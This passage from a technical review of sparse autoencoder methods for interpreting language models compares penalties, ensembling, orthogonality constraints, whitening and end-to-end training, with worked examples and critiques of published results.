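The penalty disabled about 90 per cent of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents active. The number of shared latents therefore grew far less than the percentage did, from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699). This increase means that the penalty did more than delete latents that had no partner.

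The experiment did not include a control SAE with about 1,700 latents and no weight penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more, so some of the improvement would probably appear without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that such an SAE would learn similar features, and they describe the penalty mainly as an automatic way to choose a dictionary size. This could still be useful, since finding a good size normally requires training several SAEs. But the experiment doesn't show that penalising the weights improves the latents at a given size.

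The SAEs trained without a weight penalty also agreed unusually little, at under 2 per cent. Using their strict criterion, Paulo and Belrose found 42 per cent agreement on Pythia 160M without a penalty, more than the 35 per cent found here with one. The models and layers differ, but such a low baseline leaves a lot of room for other changes, such as longer training, to improve agreement.

### The steering experiment

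Steering means adding a latent's feature direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to see whether the text moves towards the concept the latent represents. Jedryszek and Crook picked 300 live latents at random from each of two SAEs with $k = 40$, one trained with the L2 penalty and one without. A language model wrote a description of each latent. They then steered Pythia with each latent on three prompts, always adding five times the unit-length direction. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how much the steering had changed the text's relation to the described concept, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

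Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 trials (6.3 per cent) with the unpenalised SAE and in 72 of 555 (13.0 per cent) with the penalised one. The second total is smaller because Jedryszek and Crook left out 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 latents, which had no valid description. All 300 latents from the unpenalised SAE had one.

Someone who picks a live latent at random doesn't know whether it will have a usable description. Counting the undescribed latents as failures gives 72 successes in 900 trials, or 8.0 per cent. Even if all the trials were independent, a gap at least as large as that between 57 and 72 would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that, among latents a language model can describe, those from the penalised SAE steered better.

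The penalty did not change the distribution of interpretability scores among described latents. These scores predicted steering success slightly better with the penalty (a rank correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.06 without it), but both correlations are weak.

### Training several SAEs to agree

Mutual Feature Regularization makes agreement part of the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train $N$ SAEs in parallel and add

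$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\big),$$

where $W^{(i)}$ contains the directions of SAE $i$, and MMCS is the average nearest-neighbour cosine described above. The penalty is zero when every latent has an exact match in every other SAE. The method also restarts an SAE with new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

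Marks and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. They trained two SAEs separately and measured how closely each latent matched one in the other SAE and how closely it matched a true feature. The two measures had a correlation of 0.625, so latents that matched across SAEs also tended to match true features. But in many runs, about 15 latents per SAE closely matched latents in the other SAE but resembled no true feature. These latents were rarely active. Restarting bad runs reduced their number to about five, and adding the agreement penalty eliminated them. The penalty changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4 per cent.

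The GPT-2 experiment trained five SAEs together, with $k$ from 6 to 30. At $k = 6$, reconstruction error fell from a baseline of 0.00160 to 0.00132. The paper reports this as a 21.21 per cent improvement because it divides by the smaller number, but relative to the baseline the improvement is 17.5 per cent. At $k = 30$, the error rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114. This may be because the penalty pulled SAEs with different sparsity levels towards each other, which reduced error in the sparsest and increased it in the densest.

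When SAE reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-2's loss was between 9.4 and 10.1 for SAEs trained with the method and between 9.7 and 10.8 for SAEs trained without it. The gain was consistent, but all of these SAEs were poor, since GPT-2's normal loss on this text is 3.12. Each had trained on only 2 million tokens. Marks and colleagues did not test how interpretable the GPT-2 latents were.

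Mutual training also makes agreement between SAEs weaker evidence. When two separate runs find the same latent, something in the data or the training method must have led both to it, but if the loss rewards matching, one SAE may have copied the latent from the other.

### Fixing the encoder to the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung get more agreement without linking the runs. In aligned training, they let the optimiser train an unrestricted vector $v_i$ for each latent and calculate the encoder row from it, so that the row's inner product with the feature direction is always 1:

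$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2^2}\, d_i.$$

For example, if $d_i = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $v_i = (1,\ 0)$, their inner product is 0.6. The formula adds $0.4\,d_i$ to $v_i$, which gives $w_i = (1.24,\ 0.32)$, whose inner product with $d_i$ is 1. An L2 weight penalty can shrink a rare latent's encoder row to zero, but aligned training makes this impossible.

Brzozowski and Chung based the idea on ordinary SAEs, in which most latents have an inner product near 1 or near 0. A latent's inner product had a correlation of 0.65 with how well the latent matched one in another SAE, and 0.32 with its automated interpretability score. They conclude that latents with an inner product near 0 are artefacts, and that forcing the value to 1 should prevent them.

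In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20 per cent of the latents were dead, compared with almost none in aligned ones. Aligned training also improved reconstruction at every dictionary size and sparsity penalty tested. Making each encoder row identical to its feature direction also reduced dead latents but worsened reconstruction, so it is useful that aligned training lets the two differ.

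On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and $k = 20$, aligned TopK SAEs also agreed more closely with each other than standard ones did throughout training. Part of this gain could come from dead latents, since the measure averages over the whole dictionary and a dead latent lowers the average. Comparing only live latents would show how much of the gain remains. The correlations also don't prove that forcing the inner product to 1 makes a latent interpretable, because a low inner product may be a symptom of some other fault. Brzozowski and Chung did not compare interpretability scores for aligned and standard SAEs.

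### Keeping what each run finds

If each run finds interpretable latents that others miss, one can also keep the latents from every run. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine eight SAEs in two ways. Bagging trains them separately with different seeds and averages their reconstructions. This is equivalent to using one large SAE that contains every latent, with each latent's value divided by eight. Boosting trains them in sequence, and each new SAE reconstructs the error left by the earlier ones.

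The table compares both methods on Gemma 2 2B with a single SAE that has as many latents as the whole ensemble.

| Measure | Single large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.814 |

The agreement figures are biased in favour of bagging. Gadgil and colleagues repeated each method five times and took each latent's best cosine with any latent in the other four repeats. A latent from the single SAE is therefore compared with the latents of four other SAEs, but one from bagging is compared with those of 32, because each repeat contains eight separately trained SAEs. A latent with a 10 per cent chance of recurring in any one SAE would recur in at least one of four 34 per cent of the time, and in at least one of 32 about 97 per cent of the time.

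Bagging also stores up to eight copies of each common feature. These copies make it harder to remove a concept by switching off a fixed number of latents, and bagging did worse than the single SAE on a test of this. Boosting avoids most of the repetition, but its later SAEs learn narrower latents.

As a compromise, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After a little more training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. During that training, some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions also help reconstruction.

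### When agreement misleads

Separate runs can make the same mistake because they minimise the same loss. Feature absorption is a likely example, since the absorbed code has the lower loss whatever the seed. No study seems to have measured whether absorbed latents recur across seeds, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found mixed latents at a low L0, which shows that such errors can be systematic.

Training runs can also agree because they started from the same point. Archetypal SAEs restrict each feature direction to a weighted average of fixed reference points, which k-means clustering chooses from the data. *Ablating Archetypes* traces their apparently high stability to every run having started with the same directions. With random starts on Pythia 160M, the average cosine distance between two archetypal runs was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK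 SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably inflates any match between them. In the extreme case, two copies of the Frozen Decoder baseline with the same random directions would agree perfectly, even though neither learned its directions.

Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend plotting agreement between runs throughout training. If runs start far apart and move together, the data must be making their solutions more similar. They also advise subtracting the mean activation first, because directions that share a large mean look alike whatever else they represent. In their Pythia data, this correction reduced the average cosine between k-means centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

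Latents can be right even when agreement between runs is low. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 features matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but PW-MCC was only 0.77 because the spare latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature.

Selecting for agreement can also discard real features, especially rare ones. Jedryszek and Crook cite a distillation method that kept only the most influential latents after each round of training, and just 197 out of about 65,000 survived every round. They take this as a sign that large dictionaries are highly redundant. But a language model surely represents more than 197 features, and a dictionary that small would probably lack the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations.

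## Penalties that keep feature directions apart

Even with a weight penalty, two latents can have almost the same feature direction. Orthogonality penalties discourage this by increasing the loss when directions overlap. They reduce feature absorption but make reconstruction slightly worse. However, a network may represent related concepts with overlapping directions, and a penalty can then push the SAE away from the features it is supposed to find.

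### How much overlap is unavoidable

Overlapping directions cause the interference described earlier. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and each encoder row equals its feature direction, half of one feature's strength is added to the other's latent. This makes the latents harder to interpret. It also complicates steering, because adding one direction to an activation raises the other latent too.

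Some overlap is inevitable in a dictionary with more latents than dimensions. For comparison, random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.035 in 512 dimensions and 0.017 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Even overlaps this small add up. If 50 other latents are active at a value of 1, their total leakage into one latent in 512 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.3.

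A result known as the Welch bound limits how far training can improve on this. For $m$ directions of length 1, the average squared cosine over all pairs is at least

$$\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}.$$

With 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared cosine similarity between latent directions is 0.00189, while random directions average 0.00195. A random dictionary is within about 3 per cent of the minimum, so a low average does not indicate good features. Trained dictionaries differ from random ones mainly in having some latents with very similar directions, and a penalty is useful for separating those latents.

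The idea of separating feature directions goes back at least to Till (2024), who argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) summarises Till's related argument that a dense activation has infinitely many decompositions, so an SAE whose directions are far from orthogonal may miss the true features.

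### Penalising the nearest neighbour

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each latent's overlap with its closest neighbour. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another at every training step would be too expensive, so they divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192 and compare only latents in the same chunk. If $C(i)$ is the chunk that contains latent $i$, the penalty is

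$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2.$$

The penalty has a weight of 0.25 in the BatchTopK loss. The feature directions are split into new random chunks at each training step, so each pair has a one-in-eight chance of being compared at that step. Unlike the effect of input noise, the penalty does not depend on which latents are active together.

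In the earlier two-feature example of absorption, the two directions have a cosine of 0.71, so each latent adds 0.5 to the sum. The faithful code adds nothing, so its penalty is lower.

Computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well as computing it at every step. Training then took 11 per cent longer than for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, or 4 to 5 per cent longer with smaller chunks. The Matryoshka SAE took 15 per cent longer to train than the BatchTopK SAE.

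The table shows results at an L0 of 70 for layer 20 of two language models. The second column of figures gives the average cosine between a latent's direction and its closest neighbour in the whole dictionary.

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Closest cosine | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
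| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE cut absorption by 57 per cent on Gemma and 53 per cent on Llama, and explained variance hardly changed. Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption than OrtSAE but reconstructed activations less well. For random directions in Gemma's activation space, the highest cosine similarity would be about 0.09, so OrtSAE's feature directions are nearly as spread out as random ones.

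Korznikov and colleagues' headline result is a 65 per cent cut in the absorption rate at layer 12 of Gemma, from about 0.26 to 0.09. A separate test of chunk sizes at the same layer and L0 gives rates of about 0.15 to 0.20, so the true reduction there may be smaller. They do not report any repeated training runs.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, offers a reason why absorption persists. In an optimal sparse dictionary, a general feature and a specific feature that implies it cannot both have their own latents unless their directions are identical. Separating the directions therefore does not remove the incentive to absorb. To prevent absorption, the orthogonality penalty has to outweigh that incentive.

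OrtSAE scored about the same as the other SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues report a 6 per cent gain on SCR, but that measure is unreliable. They also report that 9 per cent of OrtSAE's latents had no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.2, while 1.5 per cent of the BatchTopK SAE's latents had none in OrtSAE. This shows that the dictionaries differ, but not that the extra latents represent real features, since almost any random direction would also lack a counterpart.

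### Penalising every overlap

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalise the sum of squared overlaps over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

To save time, the sum is computed at each step for 1,024 randomly chosen latents. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, this one also discourages pairs of opposite directions.

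Their aim is to let a researcher change one concept without disturbing others. Suppose the network reads each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. Raising latent $j$ by $\delta$ then changes the reading of latent $k$ by $\delta\cos(d_j, d_k)$, and the squared changes add up to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \cos^2(d_j, d_k).$$

Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the model's output, and this bound grows with the average of this sum. For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, however, the average is at least 27 times $\delta^2$ by the Welch bound, and about 28 times $\delta^2$ for random directions. The theorem therefore supports removing unusually large overlaps, but it doesn't guarantee that an intervention affects only one feature.

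Miller and colleagues first used the penalty to fine-tune a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B on mathematical problems. They then froze the SAE's decoder, inserted the SAE into the language model and fine-tuned the model. To test interventions, they replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another in 30 word problems. With 12 names, this gave 3,960 cases.

With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In one extra test, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums led the model to write about Aquaman, but it still found the right answer. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, also inserted names more reliably under stronger penalties.

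Two measures of side effects gave less clear results. The first, the share of the original answer's tokens that survive in order in the new answer, was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. The second, the change in which latents the model used, was also worse with the weaker penalties than with none. The confidence intervals come from resampling test cases, so they don't include variation between fine-tuning runs.

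The strongest penalty also reduced the number of latents in use by about a third, which may account for part of the benefit. Interpretability scores did not differ significantly between penalties. More importantly, the language model itself changed during the second stage, so the experiment suggests that a model can learn to work with nearly orthogonal features but gives little evidence about whether the original model had such features.

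### Latents built from simpler latents

Latents can be redundant without having similar directions, because one direction may be a mixture of several others. Such mixtures can be found with a meta-SAE, a second, smaller SAE trained on the first SAE's feature directions. It reconstructs each direction from a few "meta-latents" that many directions share.

Levinson's *MetaSAEs* describes 2024 work in which Bussmann and others used this method and found that latents routinely decompose. A latent for Einstein, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Leask, Bussmann and others concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that it is doubtful whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. The problem is more pressing in larger dictionaries because they have more room for latents that represent combinations.

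*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* gives some contrary evidence. On two large embedding models, SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features, as expected if a basic set exists. The two findings are compatible, since a large SAE could learn both basic features and combinations of them.

OrtSAE's latents are harder to decompose than BatchTopK's. At layer 20 of Gemma, a meta-SAE explained 34 per cent of the variance in OrtSAE's directions and 49 per cent in BatchTopK's. This is weak evidence of better features, because random directions would be even harder to decompose. The examples are more informative. In one, a BatchTopK latent was active only on the word "Queen", and its direction was close to the sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

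Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the diagnosis into a penalty. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, with five steps for every ten of the main SAE's. If $\hat{d}_i$ is its reconstruction of direction $d_i$, the main SAE's loss gains the term

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs with a squared error of 0.1 adds 0.90 to the sum, while one with an error of 0.8 adds 0.45. Training therefore pushes each direction away from its current reconstruction.

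The main test used BatchTopK SAEs with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large, and a meta-SAE with 1,800 latents. Levinson tried nine settings and chose the one that most reduced co-occurrence, measured as the average absolute correlation between two latents being active. That setting lowered co-occurrence by 7.5 per cent from a baseline of 0.00227. But four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, and the reduction is only about 2 per cent compared with them. The strongest penalty increased co-occurrence.

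The average interpretability score rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248, on a test where a language model uses a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The penalised SAE scored higher for 51.6 per cent of matched latents. Its squared reconstruction error was 9.3 per cent higher. Replacing the original activations with the penalised SAE's reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the ordinary SAE. Levinson did not measure absorption.

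Some latents split sensibly. On Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" became separate latents for food and for web browsers. But splitting did not always make latents easier to describe. A GPT-2 latent for "too" scored 0.727, while its replacements scored 0.681 for the sense "excessively" and 0.174 for the sense "also". The Gemma results are preliminary because Levinson compared the settings before those SAEs had finished training.

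### Two related concepts

The main objection to all these penalties is that some of the network's own feature directions may overlap. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "wolf" by directions with a cosine of 0.5, which are 60 degrees apart. A penalty that forces the SAE's two directions to be at right angles turns each of them 15 degrees away from the direction the network uses.

For a text about dogs, where the "dog" feature has strength 1, using the "dog" latent alone now leaves a squared error of 0.067. A perfect reconstruction also needs the "wolf" latent to have a value of 0.26, although the text does not mention wolves. The penalty therefore either worsens reconstruction or creates the kind of leakage it is meant to prevent.

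The SAE could also learn one latent for what dogs and wolves share, and two more for how each differs from the other. It would reconstruct "dog" exactly with a value of 0.87 on the shared latent and 0.5 on the dog-specific one. The shared direction is at right angles to both difference directions, which are opposites, and OrtSAE does not penalise opposites. This resembles the split of "Queen", and it may be more useful than the original pair. But if the network never uses the shared direction on its own, the shared latent is an artefact of the SAE. Reconstruction error is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to change the activation along the shared direction and observe the network's output.

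Rare concepts are most at risk from the orthogonality penalty. The extra error of 0.067 occurs only when the concept is present, so it adds 0.00067 to the average loss for a concept in 1 per cent of inputs, and a hundredth of that for one in 0.01 per cent. The penalty is the same for both. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) therefore scales its penalty by how strongly the latents are active, and argues that this protects rare features from being lost early in training.

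Overlap also matters only if latents are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure what they call effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j].$$

If "dog" and "wolf" never occur together, their effective interference is zero despite their cosine of 0.5. If they occur together on 1 per cent of inputs, each with a value of 1, their effective interference is 0.005. Two latents with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together on 20 per cent of inputs have an effective interference of 0.01, twice as much.

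Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia 160M. The total squared overlap between directions rose during training, so the dictionary as a whole became less orthogonal. Squared effective interference, which measures the interactions that actually occurred, fell from an early peak even without a penalty.

A separate encoder can also prevent leakage without changing the feature directions. Let "dog" be $(1,\ 0)$ and "wolf" be $(0.5,\ 0.866)$. The encoder rows $(1,\ -0.577)$ and $(0,\ 1.155)$ each have an inner product of 1 with their own direction and 0 with the other, so both latents get the right values even when both concepts are present. The rows have a length of 1.155, which raises the noise variance in each latent by a third. With more latents than dimensions, no encoder can do this for every pair at once, but an encoder can come close for latents that are often active together.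 Costa and Tolooshams found that, in SAEs whose encoders were free to differ from their decoders, latents that were strongly active together tended to have overlapping directions, but the inner products between one latent's encoder row and another's direction were close to zero.

This suggests penalising those inner products but not the overlap between feature directions. Muchane and colleagues do this for the general latents of their hierarchical SAE and report far fewer dead latents. The main evidence against global penalties is still limited, because it concerns effective interference, which describes how latents combine in a reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams say that effective interference does not measure interpretability or any effect on the network's behaviour.

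### Orthogonality between levels only

A hierarchy suggests a weaker requirement. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites evidence that language models represent a general concept and its specific cases by orthogonal directions, while cases at the same level overlap. The paper calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to different levels.}$$

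"Animal" would be at right angles to "dog" and "wolf", which could keep their cosine of 0.5.

The encoder in the paper's matching-pursuit SAE encourages this structure by selecting latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Suppose an activation is twice the "animal" direction plus the "dog" direction. The first inner products are 2 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "wolf", so the encoder picks "animal" with a value of 2. It then picks "dog" with a value of 1, which leaves nothing, so the 0.5 for "wolf" disappears without any change to the directions.

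The method does less well when overlapping concepts occur together. If the activation is "dog" plus "wolf", each direction has an inner product of 1.5 with it. If the encoder picks "dog" first, it gives "dog" a value of 1.5 and then "wolf" a value of 0.75, although both should be 1. The paper proves only that each remainder is at right angles to the direction just chosen. Here, the remainder after the second step has an inner product of −0.375 with "dog", so it is no longer at right angles to that direction. The encoder therefore tends to separate levels but doesn't guarantee it.

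On synthetic trees, the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both the overlap within levels and the separation between them, while the other SAEs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not. Its reconstruction also improves with every extra step, so users can choose the number of active latents after training. However, encoding is slower because the encoder compares the part of the activation not yet reconstructed with the whole dictionary for each latent it selects.

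### Whitening the activations

Whitening changes the geometry before training starts. It subtracts the mean activation $\mu$ and rescales the result so that every direction has the same variance:

$$x' = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The SAE trains on $x'$, and multiplying its feature directions by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ converts them back.

If "dog" and "wolf" are the only two features in a two-dimensional space and vary independently, whitening makes their directions exactly orthogonal, whatever their original cosine. Converting the learned directions back restores the cosine of 0.5, so the SAE can work with orthogonal features without distorting the network's geometry. If the strengths of the two features have a correlation of 0.3, their cosine after whitening is −0.3. Whitening therefore replaces the network's overlaps with new ones that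 depend on which features occur together. (These calculations do not come from a published paper.)

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the activations unchanged but measures overlap with an inner product modified by the matrix $(W_{\mathrm{dec}}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top})^{-1}$. This is equivalent to whitening if the latents are uncorrelated and equally variable. The paper reports that feature directions are nearly orthogonal by this measure and attributes this to sparsity. However, much of this near-orthogonality follows from the algebra, because if all latents have similar weight in the dictionary, the average squared overlap under this inner product is as low as the Welch bound allows, even for an untrained SAE.

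Whitening also changes how much errors in each direction count towards the loss. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another 0.01, and the SAE misses a tenth of the variance in each. The errors are 10 and 0.001 in the original activations, but 0.1 each after whitening. Equal weighting stops the SAE from devoting most of its latents to a few high-variance directions, but it also gives as much weight to directions that may contain only noise. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) reports that whitening improved the sparse probing and disentanglement scores of ReLU and TopK SAEs on SAEBench but made reconstruction slightly worse.

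## Training on the model's output

Whitening gives every direction equal weight, whether or not the model uses it. A more direct remedy is to weight errors by their effect on the model's predictions. SAEs trained this way can match a model's performance with about half as many active latents. However, they can produce the right prediction through computations that the model does not use.

### When the smaller error does more damage

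Suppose a language model has to continue a sentence with "is" or "are", and its activation has two entries. The first is 10 in formal text and −10 in informal text. The second is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The model's score for "is" over "are" is

$$s = 0.1\,x_1 + 2\,x_2,$$

and it gives "is" a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The table shows two imperfect reconstructions for a formal sentence with a singular subject. The last column is the KL divergence $\sum_v p_v \log(p_v/\hat{p}_v)$, where $p_v$ is the original probability of token $v$ and $\hat{p}_v$ its probability after the replacement.

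| Activation | Squared error | Score | Probability of "is" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (10, 1) | 0 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 0 |
| Reconstruction (10, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.170 |
| Reconstruction (7, 1) | 9 | 2.7 | 93.7% | 0.002 |

The reconstruction with the smaller error changes the output far more. If all four combinations of formality and number are equally common, the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. An SAE that represented only formality would explain 99 per cent of the variance but omit number, which matters most for choosing the verb.

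For a small reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how quickly the output probabilities change in each direction. Squared error ignores $F$ and treats all directions alike. In the example, an error along the second direction counts 400 times as much as an equally long error along the first. (The example and its variations below do not come from a published paper.)

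In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), Olmo, Wilson and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in real models. They added random vectors to activations and recorded how much the model's loss changed. The vector's length was generally a poor predictor of the change, which could vary a thousandfold depending on the vector's direction.

A high-variance direction can also have very little effect on the model's output. The SAE described earlier devoted 593 latents to one such direction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that this was the direction of greatest variance before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Replacing the activation's component along it caused a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions by variance.

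### End-to-end training

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. At each training step, the SAE reconstructs the activations at one layer, and the rest of the model runs on the reconstructions. The loss measures how much the resulting predictions differ from the original ones. Gradients pass back through the later layers to the SAE, but the model's weights stay fixed.

They compared the standard loss with two new ones. If $a^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is its value when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at layer $l$, the model has $L$ layers, and $\phi$ is the weight of the L1 penalty, the new losses are

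$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi \sum_i |z_i|,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output+later}} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi \sum_i |z_i| + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert a^{(k)} - \hat{a}^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

The second also matches the activations at later layers. Neither includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

The main experiments used GPT-2 small and SAEs with 46,080 latents, each trained on about 410 million tokens. The table gives the L0 of SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by roughly the same amount, with the increase in brackets.

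| Layer | Standard | Output only | Output and later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

At layers 2 and 6, the SAEs also trained to match later activations needed about half as many active latents as the standard ones and degraded the model's output slightly less. The SAEs compared at layer 10 are less closely matched, because the standard one degraded the output least. Results were similar for TinyStories-1M, a small model trained on children's stories.

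End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training. Extra training or a larger dictionary did not noticeably help the standard SAEs, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The choice of baseline may explain some of it, because the standard SAEs used an L1 penalty, and Gated SAEs also halve L0 at many sites without using the model's output.

Braun and colleagues compared the interpretability of the standard SAEs and the end-to-end SAEs that matched later activations, using automated scores for about 200 latents per SAE. At similar L0, the average scores differed by no more than 0.03, and no difference was significant. At similar performance, the end-to-end SAEs scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. They also had far fewer active latents in that comparison, which may explain the higher scores.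 The test used only texts that strongly activated each latent, so it provides little evidence about near misses.

At layer 6, some of the end-to-end SAE's latents were broader than the standard SAE's. Its latents for "by" and "from" covered a wide range of contexts, while the standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "directed by". But the end-to-end SAE also had a cluster of 48 latents, mostly for the marker that separates documents, where the standard SAE had two. In a blind test by Olmo and colleagues, three people judged 384 latents and found those of end-to-end TopK SAEs slightly less interpretable than those of ordinary TopK SAEs.

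### The right output by a different route

Many different activations can produce the same output. In the example, an SAE could reconstruct (10, 1) as (0, 1.5), which has a squared error of 100.25 but gives the correct score of 3. If it always set the first entry to zero and the second to $x_2 + 0.05\,x_1$, the score would be correct for every input. This needs only one active latent per input, whereas an accurate reconstruction needs two, so sparsity favours it. The resulting latents mix number with formality, and anyone reading them would wrongly conclude that the model has no separate representation of formality.

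Braun and colleagues found signs of such detours in the SAEs trained on output alone. Later activations differed from the original ones much more than with standard SAEs, and two runs with different seeds learned quite different features. The reconstructions were also far too small. At layer 10, excluding the first token, they averaged 15 per cent of the original activation's length, compared with 91 per cent for the standard SAE. The L1 penalty favours small latent values, and GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, so a short reconstruction can still produce a similar output.

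Matching later activations removed much of the problem. Reconstruction error at the later layers was very close to the standard SAE's, and different seeds learned similar features. However, the added terms are squared errors, so they again favour high-variance directions, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may lead the SAE to learn less important features. At layer 10, the SAE's reconstruction of its own layer was still only 32 per cent of the right length.

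Matching can also miss a detour when two components add their results. Suppose one attention head in a later layer supplies the formality part of the score and another supplies the number part. The two heads contribute 1 and 2 with the original activation, but 0 and 3 with the reconstruction (0, 1.5). The later activations differ if the heads write in different directions, but if they write in the same direction, their total is 3 in both cases. A transformer also carries the earlier activation forward, which would usually expose the difference, but later layers could erase it.

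Switching off one head would detect the detour either way. With the second head off, the score falls from 3 to 1 in the original model but from 3 to 0 with the reconstruction. In a real model, a researcher could switch off many components one at a time and check whether each affects the output equally with and without the SAE. No published comparison of standard and end-to-end SAEs seems to have done this.

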